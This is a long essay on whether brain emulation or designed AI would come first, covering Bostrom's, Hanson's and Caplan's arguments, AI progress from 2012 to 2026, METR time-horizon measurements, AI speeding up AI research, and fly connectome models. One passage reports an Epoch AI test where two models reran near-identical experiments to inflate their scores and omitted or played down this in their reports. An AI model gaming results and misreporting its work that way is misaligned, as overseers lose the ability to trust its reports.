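Bostrom made the fullest case against relying on emulation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that designed AI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because the brain's architecture limits how much anyone can improve one. Even if emulation came first, people would therefore still have to go through the dangerous transition to designed AI, after an earlier dangerous transition to emulation. They might face only one such transition if designed AI came first.

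Suppose the chance of a good outcome is A if designed AI comes first. If emulation comes first, people have a chance E of getting through that transition safely and then a chance L of surviving the later arrival of AI. Emulation first is better when

E × L > A

With the workshop's A of 14%, and an 80% chance of getting through the arrival of emulations, L only has to exceed 17.5%, so emulations would only have to make AI slightly safer to justify the extra step. But someone who gives designed AI an 80% chance of going well would need L to be above 100%, which no help from emulations could achieve. Much of the disagreement about emulation stemmed from disagreement about how dangerous designed AI was. Bostrom allowed that someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, and not very worried about a second transition or about brain-inspired AI, might still prefer emulation.

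The formula also assumes that people can choose the order. Salamon had called this the part she was most uncertain about. She listed the three inputs to emulation as hardware, brain imaging, and the neuroscience needed to interpret the images. She thought more funding would probably help most with the neuroscience, but progress in any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose emulation first has a 30% chance of ending well, designed AI first 14%, and brain-inspired AI first 5%. An effort to hurry emulation produces brain-inspired AI instead with probability q, so the chance of a good outcome is

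0.30 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q

This is above 14% only if q is below 64%. Anyone who thought the effort was more likely than that to produce brain-inspired AI should not have pursued emulation, even if they wanted it. Many people at these workshops held roughly that position, which was coherent but depended on guesses about q that nobody had a good way to make.

Eth accepted most of Bostrom's reasoning but reached the opposite conclusion. He thought that as machines more closely resemble a human brain, their expected safety follows a J-shaped curve. It falls at first as they get messier inside, then rises steeply once a copy is close enough to have human values. He also considered an unsafe emulation a much smaller threat than an unsafe designed AI, because seven billion beings with human-level intelligence already existed and none had taken over the world. This argument is weak by itself, since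 no human can make a million copies of themselves or think a thousand times faster.

His better argument was that fast, capable emulations would handle the second transition better than biological people would. Emulations could also help teach an AI human values, because they could give it feedback far faster than biological people can.

Eth proposed speeding up only the work that favoured emulation over brain-inspired AI, and he chose nanoscale probes for recording from living brains. He argued that a faithful copy was unlikely without them, while a brain-inspired AI could manage with less detail. But he also expected the probes to reveal how neural circuits work, which is what the builders of a brain-inspired AI would most want to know. A participant in the LessWrong thread had likewise guessed that some emulation research would help brain-inspired AI very little. Scanning seems a better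 candidate for such research than probes, because a scan is not much use to an AI company without a theory of neurons.

### Slowing down computers to stop uploads

Fewer people thought uploads were the more dangerous technology. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer gwern (2013) asked how a world government could delay emulation if it wanted to. When a reader doubted that anyone considered emulations an existential risk, another quoted a passage from Shulman's superorganisms paper, which cites several writers who thought minds that rapidly copy themselves and evolve could drive humans extinct.

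The plan rested on the view that emulation would be fairly straightforward engineering but need enormous computing power, while a clever enough designer might get AI to run on much less. Slower progress in hardware would therefore make designed AI more likely to come first. *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips, in factories that cost billions of dollars each, so a government would have few targets to regulate. gwern declined to argue that anyone should do this.

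The essay was right about how concentrated the chip industry is and how much governments could do with that, but wrong about which technology a chip slowdown would affect. Computing power mattered more to AI than to emulation, so a slowdown after 2013 would have delayed AI at least as much as uploads. The mistake was common because nearly everyone in these discussions thought designed AI depended mainly on insight.

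### *The Age of Em*

Hanson still thought emulation would come first. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* developed his 1994 wage argument into a long description of a society of emulations, including its cities, working hours and music. In the book's main scenario, a typical copy thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month. Biological humans retire and live on their investments.

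Like the 1994 essay, the book is mostly a conditional forecast. But Eth noticed that its scenario requires more than emulation coming first. The price of emulations also has to fall below human wages, and the economy has to settle into a new pattern, before anyone builds another kind of AGI. In the meantime, the emulations would be working on AI. At a thousand times human speed, a team could do 200 years' worth of research in about ten weeks if the research required only thinking. Hanson allowed that the era might last only a year or two by the calendar, although its inhabitants would experience that as a thousand years or more.

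Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thought the scenario astronomically unlikely, but in a June 2016 review at Econlib he set the technology aside and criticised what Hanson inferred from it. He called the monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". Hanson had supported it with the example of a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the machine could copy itself in about five weeks. Caplan replied that an economy has hundreds of bottlenecks that a printer does not, from natural resources to zoning laws, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson also argued that earlier economic eras had each grown much faster than the one before. That pattern contains only two jumps, so Caplan had good reason to give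 it little weight.

Caplan also doubted that humans would enjoy a peaceful retirement. If emulations live through millennia in each human year, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they seize human property adds up. Caplan put the yearly risk at around 40%, which corresponds to about a hundred generations:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent, but institutions that survive the first few might get stronger. It is still a problem for Hanson, whose argument about growth relied on emulations living very fast, but who also wanted them to leave human wealth alone for what they would experience as an extremely long time.

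Another of Caplan's objections seems stronger now than in 2016. He argued that employers would choose to copy humble workaholics who served without complaint, and asked why emulations would not be mostly "robot-like". Much of the book's detail is based on how ordinary people behave, so it would not apply to such workers. Caplan thought this made emulations more like other AI than Hanson claimed. Companies now get compliant digital workers by training them, without having to find the right human to copy.

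In the comments, a reader named Tom West could not imagine anyone emulating a brain without learning enough to remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be cut out while the rest went on working. West agreed, but said that nobody was close to emulating a brain either. They were revisiting the old dispute about how well a brain must be understood before it can be copied. Another commenter, Mark Bahner, found it "mind-boggling" how little attention economists paid to AI, and thought its economic effects would be the most important issue in economics within two decades.

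Other critics worried more about whether uploading was desirable. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raised the possibility that uploads would not be conscious, so that replacing people with them would remove what made life worth living. It also noted that a few bombs could wipe out a civilisation concentrated in a handful of giant cities, like the one Hanson described. The article considered holding back neuroscience and brain imaging until the risks were clearer, but concluded that their benefits probably outweighed the danger in the near term. It put uploading several decades or centuries away, or even longer.

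### The 200-to-400-year estimate

Hanson's long timeline for AI, which gave emulation time to come first, relied on an informal survey. From about 2012, he asked experienced AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. About a dozen answered, typically saying 5 to 10%, and most had not noticed any acceleration. A few thought their subfield had covered less than 1% of the distance, while at least one thought machines had already overtaken people in theirs.

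If a field covers a share p of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/p years. That gives 400 years for 5% and 200 years for 10%, including the 20 years that had already passed.

The answer depends very heavily on the pace staying constant. The table shows how long the remaining distance would take if the pace began doubling at regular intervals from the day he asked.

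| Pace of progress from then on | Years left if 5% done in 20 years | Years left if 10% done in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 76 | 57 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 48 | 38 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 29 | 23 |

Even the slowest of these accelerations shortens the wait by more than two thirds. Signs of acceleration had already appeared when *The Age of Em* came out. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed several hundred machine learning researchers in 2016, and 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, while 10% said the opposite. Hanson's respondents were mostly experienced researchers from a range of older subfields who had spent much of their careers on methods that were about to be replaced.

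Asking about subfields separately caused a further problem. An expert on language and an expert on vision could each judge how far their own techniques had come, but neither could see from their own subfield that one general method, large neural networks trained on a great deal of data, would soon transform both. The meaning of "5% of the way" is also unclear, since nobody knew how much progress was needed in total. A researcher who thinks a problem needs ten more insights will give a low percentage, which will be badly wrong if the problem turns out to need more computing power instead.

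At the pace Hanson's respondents described, AI would have covered between 3.5% and 7% of the distance to human ability between 2012 and 2026. Hanson still seems unimpressed by some of what AI can do, since he compares language models to research assistants whose work needs checking. But in 2012 no program could do a research assistant's job even badly, and that change is hard to reconcile with AI having covered only about a twentieth of the distance.

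## How AI advanced without copying the brain, 2012 to 2026

In the autumn of 2012, around the time Hanson began asking researchers how far their subfields had come, a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained it at the University of Toronto, using two graphics cards made for video games. It learned to recognise objects from 1.2 million labelled pictures, without hand-written rules for each kind of object. Programs got five guesses per photograph, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

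Much of the progress since then has come from the same approach, with far more data and computing power. Few forecasters on either side had described this approach. Good's network taught by reward and punishment came close, as did Moravec's training sets at the robot factory. Most others expected people either to design an intelligent program or to copy a brain.

### How companies make a language model

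A language model is a large neural network that predicts text. Engineers choose its general layout, usually the "transformer" that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, and start with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. They then run text from books, websites and computer code through it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). Its average error on a text of T words is

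L = −(1/T) Σₜ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

A word the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the sum, and a word it gave 1/4 adds two. Software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect L, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce L. After training on trillions of words, the model holds a great deal of grammar, fact and method in its parameters, because these help with prediction. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, could translate sentences and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

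In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, reported that error falls in a regular way as training gets bigger. It was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computation cut the error by about 11%. This did not show which abilities would appear at which level of error, but it turned much of the remaining work into what Armstrong and Sotala had called grind, which they had counted as a point in emulation's favour. By 2020 an AI company could make a case to investors similar to the one for emulation, and sell products along the way.

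The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. People first write and rate sample answers so that the model learns to follow instructions. Then the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One common rule weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If the model always solves a problem, or never does, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from them.

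In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much this stage can add. It took a model that had learned to predict text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, which nobody had programmed it to do. Companies now use similar training to make agents, which are models that run code, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours.

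### What came from neuroscience

AlexNet's design goes back to recordings from real brains. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a few hundred single cells in the visual cortex of cats, without a wiring diagram. They found some cells that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to the same kind of edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this pattern in 1980, and Yann LeCun trained a similar one to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet was similar to LeCun's network but much larger.

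Language models owe less to the brain. The transformer came from work on machine translation, and its "attention" mechanism, which finds the earlier words most relevant to the current one, shares little with biological attention except the name. Backpropagation, the method for calculating how to change each parameter, did not come from neuroscience either, and in 1989 Francis Crick criticized it as an unrealistic account of how brains learn. Reinforcement learning drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn, but in 1997 neuroscientists borrowed an error signal from it to explain the firing of dopamine cells.

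Forecasters who expected brain research to lead to AI were partly right about computer vision but mostly wrong about language models. None of brain research's contributions to either field came from attempts to scan or simulate a whole brain.

### What each side got right about building AI

Hanson was right that nobody could write a mind by hand. The most determined attempt was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to type common sense into a computer. His staff entered more than 20 million facts and rules over the following decades, but the program never learned the rest by reading. The code people write for a language model can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce a small model from 2019, is about 600 lines.

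Hanson's mistake was to infer from this that AI would be late, when training could produce programs that nobody knew how to write.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about what AI was missing. In December 2008 Hanson wrote approvingly of Cyc, agreeing with Lenat that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky put more weight on finding the right general design. They resumed the argument in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for his view. Hanson answered that Go has simple rules and requires almost no knowledge of the world.

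Judging by language models, each of them was about half right. The models need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson said, and the systems that learned from little or no human data have mostly been good at games. But one general method can learn that content, whether it is law, chemistry or programming. Hanson had expected the knowledge to come from many separate efforts, and in a sense it did, since millions of people wrote the text, though they weren't trying to build an AI.

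Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would advance ahead of brain emulation has held up, but he was wrong to expect that engineers would understand intelligence before they built it. Researchers study language models after training to learn how they work, much as biologists study animals. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The team wrote that its technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

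Yudkowsky could have found a counterexample to his claim that understanding comes first in the history of engineering. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines. The steam engine does support the other half of Yudkowsky's argument, because it replaced horses without copying their muscles. His argument would have been easier to defend if he had claimed only that engineers rarely copy biology in detail.

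### Whether training on human writing is a kind of copying

People who expected emulation first could claim that language models are a loose form of it. Hanson argued in 2007 that people copy something without understanding it when it is complex and they care mainly about how it turns inputs into outputs. Companies did roughly this when they trained models to imitate human writing.

There is some mathematics behind the claim. If p is the probability with which people continue a text in each possible way, and q is the model's estimate, the average error is

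L = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) measures how unpredictable people's writing is, and training cannot reduce it. D(p, q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones, and is zero only when they match. Training can lower L only by lowering D, so it pushes the model towards writing what people would write.

The formula does not push the model to produce text the way people do, because nothing in it represents what happens inside a writer's head. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires an emulation to follow the same internal rule as the original. For example, the model that added 36 and 59 gave the right answer and explained it as a person would, but it used a different method.

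The model also does not copy any one person. It learns from millions of writers, so it can imitate a lawyer's style without having any lawyer's memories. The family and friends of someone who hoped to be uploaded would not recognise that person in the model. It also learns much less efficiently than people do. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on roughly 11 trillion, about 100,000 times as many.

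Yudkowsky objected in 2023 that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the page only had to multiply the primes. A model reading from left to right reaches the product first and would have to factor it to predict what follows. A perfect predictor would therefore not be limited to human ability. Reinforcement learning makes models resemble people even less, because it rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would have done it.

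Builders did not have to spell out human values for the machine, as Eth and others had feared they would. Both sides missed this possibility, but the imitation view explains it. Language models learned ordinary ideas of fairness, honesty and harm from what people wrote about them, and can apply those ideas sensibly when asked. This does not show that a model will act on them when it has a task to finish.

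### Measuring how much work AI can do

None of the forecasts about self-improving AI came with a measure of progress that anyone could check. The closest thing to one now is the "time horizon" that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. The longer a task takes a person, the less likely a model is to finish it. A curve of this kind describes the pattern:

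P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of anyone's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that the times are those of a newcomer with no background on the project. Success also varies more among tasks of similar length than the curve suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

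In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 110 days (3.6 months). The best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

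The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent growth more impressive, since all of it has been on tasks longer than thirty minutes, where difficulty climbs with length.

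This trend is hard to judge while it is happening. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had moved to METR since the report on biological anchors, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, but the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and the March estimate had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

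Work inside AI companies seems much harder for the models than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that extrapolating METR's trend gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. That was 133 times the 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's own estimate for its researchers' real tasks, and 177 times Google's estimate.

This is strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of ordinary work, but an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for messy tasks. If a fifth of the requests are impossible or too vague, no model can reach it at any task length. The gap is smaller at lower reliability. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. They also failed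 three quarters of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Task length alone evidently explains much less about success on a company's own work than it does on METR's tests.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement requires AI that is good at AI research in particular, and companies are trying to build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, but said that AI able to design its own successor did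 not yet exist and was "not inevitable".

More code does not mean proportionally more progress. The best estimate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability over the same period, with no change of pace. The case for acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

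AI models still fell short of human researchers in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training an AI, giving each model 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. The group compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had been exposed to. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the group allowed for its method's slower training. Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its method produced none. Newer models that had already been exposed to the human method did better but also fell short of it.

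Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Their written reasoning indicated that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its report. Sol's report omitted them. Both models produced misleading results even though they had clearly learned from human writing what a misleading result is. An emulation of a researcher might do the same, but its makers could have chosen a researcher with a better record of honesty.

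This was a single, hard task, and the human method was in the comparison because it had worked, while most ideas people try for training AI fail. But METR found a similar weakness in another kind of work. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

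These findings are consistent with a doubled pace. Researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and finding faults, and AI can do a lot of this work while people supply the ideas. This still differs from the process Good described, in which a machine designs a better machine, and from the seed AI that rewrites its own program. Each new model requires a large training run, and people have to buy the computers for it.

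### From a faster pace to an explosion

METR's report changed some forecasts abruptly. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI research in that year. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They also calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given that less than a 4% chance.

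It was reasonable to change their minds after a surprise that large, but the surprise is also a reason to treat the new dates as tentative. Those dates rest heavily on one report about one company, and they revised the forecast partly with the model that had failed in November. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted later that month. His median date for full automation was 2040.

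Tom Davidson, who studies how an intelligence explosion might unfold, separated two claims that these forecasts tend to combine. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration requires better AI to supply more research labour, that labour to add to the total research effort even if the supply of computers stays fixed, and that effort to produce better AI. Each round of this loop must also be stronger than the last.

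The middle step is the most doubtful, since researchers need computers to run their experiments. Suppose effort rises with labour raised to the power b. If b is 1/3, each doubling of effort needs eight times as much labour, but if b is 0.8, it needs only 2.4 times as much. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and METR's twofold rise in progress would fit the first case, but lines of code probably exaggerate the useful work, so b may well be higher. Davidson thought the doubled pace ruled out the strictest views about bottlenecks, because labour had grown much faster than before and computing power had not. He still thought a shortage of computers could slow progress later.

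In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each doubling took half as long as the one before. Applying that pattern to METR's measure, starting from one hour in March 2025 with a first doubling of seven months, gives a very different result from what happened.

| Pattern from March 2025 | Task length in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A doubling every seven months | about 7 hours |
| METR's measurements | up to 27 hours |
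| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | infinite since May 2026 |

Growth has been faster than the old trend, but the time each doubling takes has come nowhere near halving. On Greenblatt's and METR's figures, each doubling has recently taken about a tenth less time than the one before. Even this shortening may be due as much to people as to AI, because companies greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning in the same years.

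The table is a little unfair to the 1996 argument, which was about computer speed and predicted a runaway only once AIs had taken over the research. Strictly, that hasn't happened yet, so nobody can say the runaway is late. But the argument left out the years before then, when AI does a growing part of the work and progress speeds up moderately, which is the only kind of recursive self-improvement anyone has observed.

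### One leader or several

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its AI so fast that no one else could compete, while Hanson expected many competitors who learned from each other. So far the industry looks more like what Hanson expected. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes a race among AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to automate AI research. The lead among public models changes within weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its combined index in late October 2026. Three weeks later it ranked Google's next model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The best Chinese models are some months behind.

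Important ideas have also spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and kept the method secret. DeepSeek published its own version four months later. Hanson had asked in 2008 why one AI's discoveries would not reach other AIs. In this case they did, or at least a rival found them independently.

Shulman replied to Hanson that a leader might stay out of the market to protect its secret. In practice, AI companies sell access to their models but hide the methods, and they keep stronger models for their own use. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. Hanson had argued that a firm using its digital workers for research would give up the income from renting them out. Companies have accepted such costs. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers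 run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

Whether the field stays close depends on which companies benefit from automated research. Suppose one company is three months ahead and its AI doubles its pace, while a rival's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the rival has made 12, so the lead has grown from three months to 15. If the rival's pace doubles too, the lead is still three months of progress at the old pace, but the rival can now cover that in six weeks. OpenAI's figures suggest that it is getting faster as well, but METR has published an estimate of this kind only for Anthropic.

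## Where brain emulation stands in 2026

In 2026, the few hundred people working on brain emulation were still trying to emulate a fly's brain accurately, while AI companies were racing to automate their own research. Emulation researchers had much better brain maps than in 2008, partly because AI had become good at tracing neurons.

### The maps

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells through electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

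That map leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, through which a fly's brain controls its legs and wings. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the cord. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*. Researchers described it in 2025, but it reached a wide public only in September 2026, when Google, one of the partners, promoted it in the post *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

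Researchers have mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The consortium also recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive and watching videos, so researchers can compare what a cell did with how it was wired. An emulation needs this kind of data, but the piece is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have proofread only some of its neurons. In a similar-sized piece of human cortex, people had fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons by 2025.

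### Eon's fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup whose advisers include Hanson and Sandberg, announced that the company had uploaded an animal. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) lists four ingredients: the map of connections between neurons, the number of synapses in each connection, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model of a neuron. In Eon's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and eats.

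The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. The voltage v of each neuron, in millivolts, follows the equation

20 dv/dt = (−52 − v) + g

with time in milliseconds. The neuron rests at −52 and fires if v rises above −45, after which v resets. The input g fades within a few milliseconds. When another neuron fires, it changes g by 0.275 for every synapse between the two, upwards if it excites and downwards if it inhibits. With these numbers, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Few pairs of neurons share that many, so a neuron normally fires only when several inputs arrive close together. Every neuron has the same settings, and Shiu's team tuned only the 0.275.

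Eon attached this brain to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain model only sends them commands such as how fast to walk and which way to turn, using a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Eon also calls the activity of the visual neurons somewhat "decorative" because it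 has so little influence on what the fly does.

Andregg also wrote that the fly has "91% behavior accuracy", without saying what he had counted. The number probably comes from Shiu's earlier work, in which the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. If so, it is a good score for a brain model without a body, but it does not mean that the fly in the video behaves like a real fly 91% of the time.

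Eon acknowledges that its simulated fly largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. The strengths of the fly's connections never change, so it cannot form long-term memories. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that a human emulation without this ability would be severely confused. The fly also has nothing recognisable from the life of the animal whose brain was scanned. Calling it an upload is therefore a very loose use of the word, although the model uses a real animal's wiring and some of its behavior depends on that wiring.

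### How much the wiring contributes

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded within two weeks with what her team called a "digital sphinx". According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the team connected a simulation of the nervous system of a roundworm, a legless animal with 302 neurons, to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked.

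A trained link between brain and body can therefore produce realistic walking from almost any network. Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly brains at Janelia, said that a random network connected to a body the way Eon's was might also produce walking, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. Shiu partly agreed. He said the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

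The sphinx is a strong objection to treating Eon's walking as evidence of emulation, but a weaker one for the feeding and grooming, because the wiring determines which neurons in Shiu's model respond to sugar or to a touch on the antennae. It applies most directly to controllers like the one in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which takes its structure from the fly's wiring and is trained to move the body.

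In September the male fly's map set off a craze for videos of fly brains playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling robots. Mineault looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not use the fly's wiring for the whole path from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it had overtrained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the fly's wiring or adjusted the wiring itself by training, which Mineault thought made the wiring irrelevant.

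A better experiment followed in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They used the same neuron equation as Shiu and did not train the network. They then connected it to a virtual body, which searched for 32 odor sources in nine walled arenas. For comparison, they randomly rewired the network, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

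| Controller | Share of odor sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Randomly rewired | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The mushroom body is the part of an insect's brain where it learns about odors. The wiring clearly matters here, whereas Turaga could not tell whether Eon's fly was any better than a random network. But the wiring played a fairly narrow role in finding the odor. A hand-written rule chose which way to turn by comparing the odor on the fly's left and right, and the network supplied a number for how attractive the odor was. In a separate test with three odor sources, the team fixed that number at roughly its normal value, and the randomly rewired fly then reached an average of 2.55 sources.

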